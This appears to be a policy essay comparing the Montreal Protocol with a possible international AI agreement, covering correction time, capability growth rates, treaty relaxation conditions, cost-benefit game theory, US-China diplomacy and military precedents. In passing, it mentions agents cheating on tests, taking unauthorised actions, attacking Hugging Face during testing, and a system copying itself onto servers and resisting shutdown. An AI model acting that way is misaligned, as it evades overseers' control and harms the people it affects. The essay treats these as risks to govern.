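By the tests used for the other conditions, the evidence of harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks is already as good as the ozone negotiators needed. Larger uplift studies could produce an agreed measure for biological weapons, and independent access to company records could produce one for agents' unauthorised actions. The condition is not met for extinction. A panel could track smaller failures instead, much as the ozone negotiators tracked the ozone layer rather than waiting decades to count skin cancers. But they already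 knew that less ozone meant more ultraviolet light, and nobody has established a comparable link between an agent that cheats on a test and one that could end human control.

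## Comparing the time available for correction

A shared measure of harm is only useful if states still have time to act on it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had that time. Their first cuts were inadequate, but the damage grew slowly enough for them to make deeper cuts before ozone thinned badly over most of the world.

### Why the ozone treaty could start weak

The harm from CFCs depends on how much has built up in the atmosphere, and they take a very long time to leave it. The average lifetime is about 57.5 years for CFC-11, by the estimate Montzka's team used, and roughly 90 years for CFC-113 and 100 for CFC-12. CFC-115 lasts for several centuries. If all emissions of a gas stopped, the share still in the air after t years would be

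share remaining = e^(−t ÷ lifetime)

After 50 years, about 42 percent of the CFC-11 and 61 percent of the CFC-12 would still be there.

Because of these long lifetimes, negotiators could settle for a weak first step without doing much additional harm. If the atmosphere already holds 20 years' worth of a gas at the current rate of emissions, delaying a complete ban by one year adds at most 5 percent to the stock. The ozone layer could still recover once emissions stopped.

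The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) puts the Antarctic recovery later, in the 2070s.

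An old exemption threatens the schedule. The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals), because the parties assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that these emissions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Together with space debris, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The parties can still close the exemption, so their mistaken early assumption may lead to a delay rather than the loss of the ozone layer.

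Evidence that the ozone layer was recovering was also slow to arrive. Scientists reported the first direct satellite evidence in 2018, 31 years after the treaty was signed. Weather can also hide the trend. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because of an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind around Antarctica that traps cold air. NOAA (2026) quotes Paul Newman, a NASA-affiliated scientist, as saying the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the harmful chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. Someone who judged the treaty by that year alone would have thought it was failing. The parties could judge it better because they also had measurements of the gases themselves, which respond to emission cuts much sooner than the ozone does.

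Even so, ozone loss was not entirely gradual. At ground-level pressure, all the ozone above the hole's thinnest point would have formed a layer 1.9 millimetres thick in 1979 but only 1.2 millimetres thick in 1985. The layer kept thinning after the treaty took effect, reaching a record low of 0.7 millimetres in 1994. The negotiators were lucky that this unforeseen collapse happened over a nearly uninhabited continent and that it was reversible.

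### How much AI could change in the same time

The paper that reported the ozone hole appeared in May 1985. States signed the Protocol 28 months later, and it took effect 44 months after the paper appeared. We can use METR's "time horizon" to see what such intervals would mean for AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's tasks are mostly software work.

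Several readings from 2026 suggest that this length doubles about every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, in which the model must succeed 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives "roughly every four months". The growth factor over an interval is

growth = 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

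so 28 months hold 7 doublings, and 44 months hold 11. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, supports both slower and faster rates, depending on which years one includes:

| Doubling time | Growth in 28 months | Growth in 44 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR, 2019 to 2025) | 16 times | about 80 times |
| 4 months (several 2026 readings) | 128 times | about 2,000 times |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | about 760 times | about 34,000 times |

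If a warning came when AI systems could handle 17-hour tasks, and states signed a treaty 28 months later, growth at the middle rate would mean that systems could by then handle tasks of about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Emissions of a CFC growing by 5 percent a year would rise by 12 percent over the same period.

These figures are a guide to the pace, not a forecast. METR's longest measurements are unreliable, so nobody can now confirm that the doubling has continued. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Steady growth on one scale is compatible with doubling on another, but how fast progress appears depends heavily on the measure used. Danger also does not rise in proportion to the time a model can work without help. A model that works 128 times as long might be no more dangerous,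 or it might have crossed a threshold that matters a great deal.

Even the slowest rate in the table gives a factor of 16 between warning and signature. An AI treaty negotiated at the speed of the ozone treaty would probably regulate systems quite unlike the ones that prompted it.

### Which AI harms people could undo

The speed matters less where people can reverse the damage afterwards, as they can with ozone and with some AI harms. A company that runs a model on its own computers and offers it over the internet can switch it off or replace it the same day. This removes the source of the harm, but it doesn't undo advice the model has already given, and withdrawal gets more expensive as hospitals or banks come to depend on the service.

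Published weights are different because the developer no longer controls them. If people find a year after release that an open-weight model can help a novice make a pathogen, a new law can stop companies from hosting it but cannot delete the copies on private drives. The same applies to stolen weights.

A loss of control might be permanent too. People could perhaps shut down a system that had copied itself onto a few servers, as they remove other malicious software, but a system that could anticipate their attempts and controlled essential infrastructure would be harder to shut down. Nobody can say in advance which case they would face.

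### Whether irreversible harm rules out a gradual approach

People who favour a strict limit from the beginning can argue that gradual tightening depends on seeing what goes wrong under a rule and then improving it, which would be too late if the first failure were irreversible.

As stated, the argument is too broad. Skin cancer deaths caused by ozone loss were irreversible, but the ozone treaty could still work by tightening its controls gradually, because each year of delay caused a limited number of deaths. The argument is strong only for harms that are both irreversible and very large in a single step. Extinction is the clearest case, and an engineered pandemic might be another. The argument does not apply to most fraud or faulty software.

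Sceptics of catastrophe such as Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI's effects spread slowly, because organisations take a long time to adopt a technology for important work, however well it performs in tests. If so, METR's doublings greatly overstate how fast the danger grows, and governments would have years to see what happens in the first hospitals or power companies to hand over real decisions. This argument is persuasive for harms that require wide adoption, such as job losses or dependence on a few suppliers, but much less so for harms that one user or developer can cause. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing, before any customer had adopted them.

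The other reason for optimism is that smaller accidents usually come before large ones. For this to help, the small accidents must have the same causes as the large one, people must notice them, and there must be enough time to respond. The last requirement can be put roughly in numbers. Suppose systems become dangerous at some multiple of the task length they can handle when the warning comes, and call that multiple the margin. Then

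longest safe response = doubling time × log₂(margin)

With a doubling time of four months and a margin of 8, states have 12 months. Turned round, the formula gives the margin that each kind of response requires:

| Response | Time taken | Margin needed at a 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate and sign a new treaty, at ozone speed | 28 months | 128 |
| Bring a tightening vote into force under the ozone rules | 6 months | 2.8 |
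| Wait out one thirty-day period | 1 month | 1.2 |

Nobody knows the real margin, and danger may not depend on task length in any regular way. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to notice an accident and argue about it. Even so, small accidents are far more useful to states that already have an agreement with a working procedure for tightening it than to states that have yet to start talks. The gap between the first row and the others is large enough for this to hold despite most of the uncertainty.

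A written procedure is not enough, though. The ozone parties have one, and in November 2026 they were still discussing why the air contains more HFC-23 than governments report, a delay they can tolerate with a gas. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, the parties encouraged members to share data voluntarily and asked for further analysis, but could not agree on arrangements for hosting new monitoring stations.

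As with ozone, there is therefore time for correction when AI harms spread through adoption or when a company can end them by withdrawing a service, but not when a catastrophe happens in one step. An agreement could compensate in part by setting its limits well short of the suspected danger and giving a small body the power to tighten them within weeks. But governments would then have to make the hardest concessions at the start, when the evidence was weakest, whereas the ozone negotiators could leave those for later.

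### Knowing when to relax a limit

An agreement that starts strict will eventually have to loosen, or its members will leave. Finke looked at eight cases, including nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties, and found none that specifies conditions for ending its restrictions. They mostly cover what happens if a state wants to leave early. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, allows parties to withdraw, but none has.

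Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement capping compute, with some states that are weaker in AI outside it. He also assumes that members cannot physically stop one another from training models, so a violator would mainly damage its own reputation. A "relaxation condition" is whatever must happen before the members raise the cap. Finke grades seven possible conditions on four criteria. Accuracy means the condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies are trying hard to satisfy it. Verifiability means everyone can tell when the condition has been met. The other two criteria are how much freedom the condition leaves each state and whether earlier treaties have used something similar with success.

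| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | State freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the cap is permanent unless all agree | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
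| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that members will write later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy first, then state freedom, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on his assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that were less afraid would care more about keeping their freedom and less about accuracy.

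Only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy, and it is the hardest to define. Members could ask a council of experts whether the agreement would make human extinction within, say, 25 years much less likely. But a government might weigh the risks differently or be more cautious than the council, and so not want to be bound by its answer. Members could instead give the council a list of technical problems that researchers must solve first, like the lists of unsolved problems with prizes that mathematicians have published. Finke also suggests asking each state for a plan for handling effects such as rapid job losses. He considers none of these sufficient alone.

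The absence of incidents is easy to check, but it is a weak test of whether a cap can be relaxed. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. An opponent of relaxation could cause incidents on purpose. A quiet period under a cap is also little evidence of what would happen without one, or even of how safe AI is under the cap. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10 percent a year, five years would still pass without one 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

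Finke therefore recommends the option that he grades only in part. The Vienna Convention left restrictions for later, but Finke would apply them at once because AI develops exponentially, while ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear. The new organisation would use its five years to write conditions covering loss of control of AI systems, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The members would then have to accept those conditions, extend the agreement by two years or end it.

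A state could also leave on four months' notice after an extraordinary event. He has in mind an outsider acquiring enough chips for a training run at the cap and starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the members would have roughly that long to respond. If no outsider could catch up this way, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

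The plan is a sensible way to deal with having to write good conditions before anyone knows enough, but it is weak if the members deadlock. A state that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension, and the cap would end without any finding that AI had become safe. Keeping the cap until everyone agreed to lift it would avoid this, but would let a state that was behind in AI hold the others back indefinitely. Finke mentions a compromise in which the consent of a chosen group of members would be enough. How well that worked would depend mostly on which members were chosen.

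Developers could also prepare for a fixed end date. If sales of AI chips kept growing 2.5 times a year, the world would be buying nearly 100 times as much computing power each quarter after five years, and developers could put much of it into training as soon as the cap ended. This is a reason to raise the cap in small steps, as Finke expects will happen, and to leave time to observe the results of each one. As a start, he proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on what the risks are and which methods would reduce them. He expects many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

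## Weighing the cost of restraint for each leading state

A limit that starts strict also imposes its costs early. The American government faced a similar problem with CFCs, because companies would have to pay for new coolants and equipment at once, while the health benefits would arrive over more than a century. It still concluded that controls were well worth the cost, and by its figures they would have been worthwhile even if no other country had joined in.

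### What the United States expected to gain on ozone

The figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), the official study behind the American rules on CFCs. Barrett tabulated them in *Environment and Statecraft*. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) used Barrett's table to explain why the United States embraced the ozone treaty but rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement. The amounts below are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only the United States.

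| Policy | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | – | 50% |
| CFC freeze, with other countries | 3,314 | 7 | 3,307 | About 8% |
| Montreal cuts, with other countries | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 | 1.2% |
| Montreal cuts, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 | 49% |

Acting alone, the United States could delay ozone loss but hardly change the state of the ozone layer in 2100, because other countries' emissions would keep growing. The expected loss by 2050 was 15.7 percent with no controls, 10.4 percent if only the United States acted and 1.9 percent under the treaty. The delay would prevent enough skin cancer deaths to make the benefits of acting alone about 65 times the cost.

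The Montreal Protocol was worth $2,202 billion more to Americans than acting alone, at the same cost of $21 billion. The United States therefore had a strong reason to recruit other countries, but no reason to wait for them. Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated.

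The exact amounts are somewhat suspect. Nearly all the benefits came from putting a money value on avoided skin cancer deaths, and EPA expected 3.7 million extra deaths among Americans born before 2075 if nobody controlled CFCs. Sunstein notes that the agency may have had an interest in making the agreement look good. Using a Canadian study, he roughly estimates worldwide net benefits at about $900 billion, a quarter of what EPA claimed for the United States. His estimate counts far fewer deaths and stops in 2060. But only enormous errors would reverse the conclusion, because even at $65 billion, the top of EPA's cost range for its strictest option, acting alone would have returned about 21 times its cost.

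EPA published this final version almost a year after the signing, so it cannot have persuaded the negotiators. An earlier study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers had more influence. In 1987 EPA wanted strict controls but the White House budget office was sceptical, and the Council's finding that the benefits far outweighed the costs helped settle the argument. The Senate had already voted 80 to 2 for a cut of at least half.

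American officials saw Kyoto very differently. Influential studies suggested that the United States would lose even if every party complied. Sunstein claims only that officials believed the treaty was a bad deal and acted accordingly, not that the studies were right.

### The size of the two industries

The CFC industry was small. Producers charged $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram in the 1980s, and the National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) used a price of $2.25. Common estimates put world output in the mid-1980s at about a million tonnes a year, so annual sales were probably between $1.3 billion and $2.3 billion, or roughly $4 billion to $5 billion in today's money. Scher's higher figure of around $10 billion may include more than the chemicals themselves.

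The Carnegie Endowment expects the biggest American technology companies to spend $670 billion on computing clusters this year, more than a hundred times those CFC sales. AI revenue is lower and less certain. Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, from one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both figures are unaudited and extrapolate a full year's sales from a recent period. Together they come to about 25 to 35 times the CFC industry's sales.

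The cost of restraining an industry differs from the industry's size, though. EPA's $21 billion was the present value of the extra cost to Americans of using fewer CFCs up to 2075. Consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so that is about $65 billion in today's dollars, a tenth of one year's spending on AI clusters.

For some uses, replacing CFCs saved money. The hydrocarbons that replaced them in spray cans cost $0.65 a kilogram, so manufacturers spent less even after paying to handle a flammable gas safely. This helps explain why the United States could ban most CFC spray cans nine years before the treaty.

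EPA also left out transfers from one group of Americans to another. If a rule made CFCs scarce and their price rose, customers would lose what producers gained, and the country as a whole would be no poorer. Anyone estimating the cost of an AI limit should do the same. If a limit let existing developers charge more because they faced less competition, the higher prices would not in themselves be a national loss.

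President Trump used a different measure when he said in November that he was open to "reasonable" AI rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. If he meant the market value of AI companies, that is a poor guide to the national cost, because some of their expected profits would come at the expense of other American firms. But a president has political reasons to care about a stock market fall even if it doesn't make the country poorer.

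### Stopping AI and slowing its frontier

Slowing the development of more capable models would cost much less than giving up AI. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, people could keep using existing models. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to a country, and better models would add another 50 each year:

| Policy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Loss over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
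| No limit | 100 | 150 | 200 | 0 |
| Progress at half speed | 100 | 125 | 150 | 75 |
| No new capability | 100 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| No use of AI at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 450 |

On these invented numbers, freezing capability costs a third as much as stopping. A freeze would cost less if people kept finding new uses for the models they had, and more if better models would have added value faster.

A freeze would continue to cost the country after it ended. If progress resumed at its old pace in year 4, the country would still get 100 a year less than it would have without the freeze, until developers caught up. Companies that had bought chips in the hope of selling better models would also lose part of their investment, even though the chips still worked.

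### Two states deciding whether to hold back

A government has to weigh this cost against the danger that restraint removes, which depends partly on what its rival does. Suppose two states are each deciding whether to race towards more capable AI or to hold back. A catastrophe would cost each of them 100. Its probability is 10 percent if both race, 8 percent if one restrains itself and 2 percent if both do. Restraint costs a state c, in the same units as the catastrophe. The table gives a state's expected loss, which is 100 times the probability of catastrophe, plus c if the state restrains itself:

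| | The other state races | The other state restrains itself |
|---|---|---|
| This state races | 10 | 8 |
| This state restrains itself | 8 + c | 2 + c |

If the other state races, restraint pays when 8 + c is less than 10, so c must be below 2. If the other state restrains itself, restraint pays when 2 + c is less than 8, so c must be below 6. Both states prefer joint restraint to a race when 2 + c is less than 10, so c must be below 8. This gives four ranges:

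| Cost of restraint | What a state wants to do | What an agreement must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Restrain itself whatever the other does | A way to bring others in |
| 2 to 6 | Restrain itself if sure that the other will | Confidence in the other side |
| 6 to 8 | Sign a pact, then break it while the other keeps it | Detection and penalties |
| Above 8 | Race | Nothing would be enough without outside payments or penalties |

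At a cost of 4, each state loses 6 if both keep a pact. Breaking it would raise the cheat's own loss to 8, so neither has a reason to cheat. But a state that restrained itself while its rival raced would lose 12, so it needs some assurance. If it thinks the other will restrain itself with probability q, restraint is the better choice when

q > (c − 2) ÷ 4

If restraint has a cost of 3, a state needs to be only 25 percent sure that the other will comply. At a cost of 4 it must be more than 50 percent sure, and at 5 more than 75 percent. Inspections that raised each side's confidence from 60 to 80 percent would therefore make a pact possible at a cost of 5, even if they missed some violations.

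When the cost of restraint is 7, trust does not help a pact hold. Both states lose 9 under a pact and 10 in a race, but a state that secretly raced while the other kept the pact would lose only 8 and leave the other losing 15. The pact would hold only if the expected penalty for cheating were greater than 1.

On ozone, the United States was below 2. Sunstein thinks it plausible that many other countries would make large cuts only if others did too, which puts them between 2 and 6. Developing countries did not think cuts were worth the cost to them. He suggests one reason may have been that skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens light-skinned people. The treaty could start with countries willing to act and then try to bring in the rest.

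### How beliefs about risk change the answer

All the thresholds rise and fall with the perceived risk. Suppose restraint costs a state 5. As before, one state's restraint removes a fifth of the risk and joint restraint removes four-fifths. The state's position then depends on how likely its government thinks a catastrophe would be if both raced:

| Probability of catastrophe if both race | Position of a state whose restraint costs 5 |
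|---|---|
| Below 6.25% | No pact pays |
| 6.25% to 8.3% | It wants a pact but would gain by cheating |
| 8.3% to 25% | It restrains itself if sure that the other will |
| Above 25% | It restrains itself alone |

Two officials could agree on the cost of a treaty and on how much it would reduce the risk, yet disagree about signing it because one put the risk at 5 percent and the other at 10, the two medians in Grace's survey of AI researchers. In this example, the treaty is not worth signing if the risk is 5 percent, but both sides would want to keep it if the risk is 10 percent.

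Much of the dispute over an AI treaty is about which range applies. A government that shared Scher's view of superintelligence would accept a very high cost to prevent it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions could make a catastrophe more likely, restraint has no safety benefit to offset its cost.

EPA's method helps explain why people who take AI risk seriously find the case for restraint so clear. A 1 percent chance of AI killing every American equals about 3.4 million expected deaths, close to the 3.7 million skin cancer deaths the agency predicted would occur without controls. By that measure, a policy that eliminated the 1 percent risk would be worth nearly as much to the United States as the ozone treaty. But EPA based its estimate on research linking ultraviolet light to cancer, and nobody has comparable evidence for the 1 percent figure.

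Governments may also disagree about how much one state can achieve alone. If a single racing state is as dangerous as two, the probability stays at 10 percent until both stop. Neither state would then restrain itself alone, however low the cost. But a pact would be more stable, because a state that broke it would face the full risk again. Each would keep to the pact as long as restraint cost less than 8, and there would no longer be a range of costs in which both want a pact but each gains by cheating. The example leaves out any military advantage from being ahead, which could make cheating worthwhile again.

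### Where the United States and China stand

The American government acts as though a general limit on AI would do more harm than good, even if China joined. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump called AI "almost completely good" despite "some bad elements", and said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next day his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States "must stay ahead". The White House accord of September, which the Associated Press reported is voluntary, covers internal controls and outside auditors but does not limit how much AI training anyone does.

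Other statements sound more favourable to limits. Frudd reports that after the summit Trump said he and President Xi Jinping "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", and announced "joint guardrails". These statements need not contradict the speech, because a government that thinks the risk is small but real will accept measures that require little sacrifice, and the steps the two countries have agreed so far require little.

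In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The American text calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

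After the Shenzhen meeting, he announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That also fairly describes the other steps, since none of them requires either country to train less.

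China's position is harder to judge. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's account, which concerned military decisions. But in July Xi also urged other countries to take advantage of open-source AI, and he has since proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Spreading open models would make a limit harder to enforce.

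A joint freeze might hurt China less than the United States because it would stop the leader from pulling further ahead. It might also hurt China more, if it preserved the American advantage in chips and models. Chinese statements do not show which view China's leaders take. A government that wants a pact it can trust and one that hopes to cheat would both promise to hold back if the other side did, and a government that wants no pact can still praise cooperation. If either country accepted inspectors in its own data centres, that would be better evidence of its intentions, because a government that meant to race would have much more to lose from inspection.

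American policy could change. After the Shenzhen meeting, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports. Republicans had lost ground in that month's midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But Trump is still president, and his objection to rules that destroy value would apply to almost any general limit.

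By the tests used for the other conditions, the requirement that a leading state gain by acting alone is not met in late 2026, or more precisely, neither government acts as though it were met. The United States' position on AI is closer to the one it took on the Kyoto Protocol than to the one it took on ozone.

### How the ozone treaty moved hesitant states

The ozone treaty did not need every country to gain as much as the United States did. Suppose one state would lose 1 by restraining itself and another would lose 9. The first state would restrain itself even if the other did not, leaving the risk at 8 percent. If the second state joined, the risk would fall to 2 percent, a reduction worth 6 to each state. But the second state would lose 9 by joining, so it would end up 3 worse off.

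A payment of between 3 and 6 would leave both states better off. A trade penalty of more than 3 for staying out could have the same effect, if the state imposing it lost less than 6 by doing so. This assumes that the payment stops, or the penalty starts, if the second state breaks its promise.

The Montreal Protocol used both trade limits and aid. *An International Climate Success Story* (Rooper, 2024) describes the trade limits as a "stick" that removed the competitive advantage of staying outside the treaty, and the money and technical help as "carrots". The trade limits could work early because the first members included all the major producers. India and China had argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for over 90 percent of CFCs. In response, the parties offered looser limits on CFCs and later a fund that, by Sunstein's account, started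 at $400 million.

That was less than 0.02 percent of the $2.202 trillion that the United States alone expected to gain from other countries' participation. An AI agreement might produce much smaller gains from which to fund such payments. A leading state that thought a general limit would leave it worse off would have no gain to share and might itself expect compensation.

### Whether access to chips could do the same

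Trade limits on advanced chips seem like a natural equivalent of those in the ozone treaty, since the chips come from a few suppliers and nearly every country that wants to develop AI needs them. Events in 2026 suggest that such limits would influence China less than most other countries. The best AI chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Bessent says China has ordered few of them while it tries to develop its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thinks China is "probably many years behind". If so, it might value an offer of better chips, but the risk of another cut-off would also give it a reason to keep building its own.

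Chip access works as an incentive only if a state can earn it. In November the US Commerce Department began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using data centres there. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China threatened countermeasures. The Montreal Protocol exempted outsiders that kept to its limits, but the reported American rule offers China no similar exemption. Trump has also suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. China could then get the chips by waiting, without changing how it develops AI.

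Washington could instead offer to relax its controls if China met published conditions, such as accepting inspections or a compute cap. But the controls are partly meant to preserve the American lead, which Bessent wants to keep. The United States would have to give up some of that lead to make the offer credible.

Chips also make an awkward reward because they increase the recipient's ability to break the agreement. Chinese companies owned the equivalent of a little over 1 million H100s at the end of 2025, so selling them another million would roughly double their computing power. If the agreement collapsed, China would still have the chips. By contrast, when the ozone treaty's fund paid to convert a factory, the recipient became less able to make CFCs.

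Renting out computing power would avoid much of this problem. Members could buy time in monitored data centres, and the owner could cut them off if they broke the rules. This might attract countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, which could get useful AI services without building a frontier industry. The November rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, so they could already build and run such data centres in those countries.

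These countries could therefore gain from joining if the suppliers offered access on clear terms and kept their promise. Rented computing would do much less to persuade China, which is building its own supply, and it could not persuade the United States, whose companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Those two governments would need to conclude that they would lose less from restraint, or that racing was more dangerous, than they now think. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could help persuade them of the danger if American and Chinese testers examined the same models and got the same alarming results. Reassuring results would give both governments less reason to accept a limit.

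## Allowing for military and strategic value

Payments can make up for lost income, but a government that thinks it needs a technology to survive a war is unlikely to give it up for money. The ozone negotiators hardly faced this problem. CFCs were used to cool food and clean circuit boards, and no government thought that giving them up would leave it open to attack. Halons, the gases used to fight fires, were the partial exception.

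### Halons in tanks and aircraft

Tank crews sit close to the fuel, which a shell can turn into a mist that explodes inside the vehicle. Many tanks therefore have a system that floods the crew compartment with halon 1301 within a fraction of a second. *Eliminating Dependency on Halons*, Taylor's guide for the UN Environment Programme, also lists aircraft engines and ships' engine rooms as places where armed forces had no replacement for halons that fitted their existing equipment. A new gas had to put out fires in extreme conditions, take up little space and not poison the people nearby.

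The parties to the Montreal Protocol ended halon production in industrialised countries at the start of 1994. They could still allow production for an "essential" use, meaning one that was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society, had no feasible alternative and could not be supplied from existing stocks. Taylor, who co-chaired the treaty's halon committee, saw no need for such an exemption for the military, because the treaty let people keep using existing halon. Armed forces removed it from computer rooms, where sprinklers or other gases could replace it, and stored it for tanks and aircraft.

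The American military's reserve of ozone-depleting substances opened on 1 January 1994. It supplied only uses that directly affected combat, which excluded office air conditioning, according to the US Department of Defense's *History of the Army ODS Reserve* (2020). The Abrams tank has accounted for up to 70 percent of the halon the Army issues in a year. Engineers found a substitute for crew compartments, an HFC mixed with baking soda, and the Army uses it in newer vehicles such as the Stryker. But refitting all the older vehicles would cost too much, and as the Army kept extending their service lives, it pushed back the end of its need for halon from 2020 to 2050. British forces also have a bank for critical uses, listed in the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 418 Leaflet 7* (2023).

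Jensen Hughes, a fire-safety consultancy, reports that the treaty's technical committee expects the world's supply of halon 1301 for continuing uses to run out in 2035, give or take four years. That is 11 to 19 years before the Army's date, though the Army may have enough in its own stockpile. The treaty's parties warned in a decision published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat that slow progress on alternatives could lead some users to return to halons.

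Armed forces also used a lot of CFC-113, mostly because their own specifications required contractors to use it. CPEO, an American environmental group, complained about this requirement. Officials could rewrite the specifications, whereas tank crews could not do without fire protection. *Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1991), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the Pentagon had not done enough to change such specifications or to say which uses were critical to its missions.

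An AI agreement could copy the halon arrangement by letting armed forces keep the models they already have, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would let everyone do. But the military value of an AI model depends on what the enemy has. Halon made in 1993 still puts out fires, and a tank crew gains nothing from having twice as much as the other side, whereas a model from 2026 could be of little use against a rival's model from 2029. An exemption for essential military uses would not solve this problem, because it would permit the training runs that rivals fear most.

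### A rule about powerful weapons

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that there is no clear historical case of major powers holding back a powerful military technology without having a ready substitute for it. They mean another weapon that does the same job, not a safer civilian product like those that replaced CFCs. They give reasons for discounting each of three treaties that look like exceptions.

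| Treaty | What it restricts | Why they discount it |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Such weapons had little military use at the time, and the treaty limited deployment rather than development |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making and storing biological weapons | The weapons could harm the side that used them, and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent |
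| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against nuclear missiles | The defences would not have changed the balance of power |

They add that compliance in space was easy to check, but that nobody thought compliance with the biological weapons treaty could be checked. States signed it anyway because they did not see a violation as a critical threat to their security. The Soviet Union then broke the treaty on a large scale. The United States left the missile defence treaty once the technology began to look workable.

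If the rule holds for AI, a general limit would have to give the United States and China the security they expect from more capable models in some other way. The ozone treaty provides no precedent for doing this.

### How strong the rule is

Very few technologies could have broken the rule. It applies only to weapons that are powerful, have no substitute and became the subject of serious talks between major powers. Suppose there have been three such cases and all three attempts failed. If each attempt had a chance p of success, independent of the others, the chance that all three would fail is

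(1 − p)³

If each attempt has a 63 percent chance of success, the probability of three failures in a row is still 5 percent. Three failures therefore cannot rule out even a fairly good chance of success next time, and ten would rule out only chances above about 26 percent.

It is also hard to say what would count as an exception, because any weapon that states gave up could look weak or replaceable afterwards. The argument is well supported for biological weapons, because British analysts wrote at the time that these weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of nuclear bombs. It is weaker for missile defence. The 1972 treaty banned developing and testing defences based at sea, in the air or in space, as well as deploying them, and neither side could know then how well future systems would work. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on deterrence in AI, interprets the treaty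 as a way of keeping both superpowers vulnerable to attack, so that neither would be tempted to strike first. On that reading, they restricted missile defence partly because they feared the consequences if it worked.

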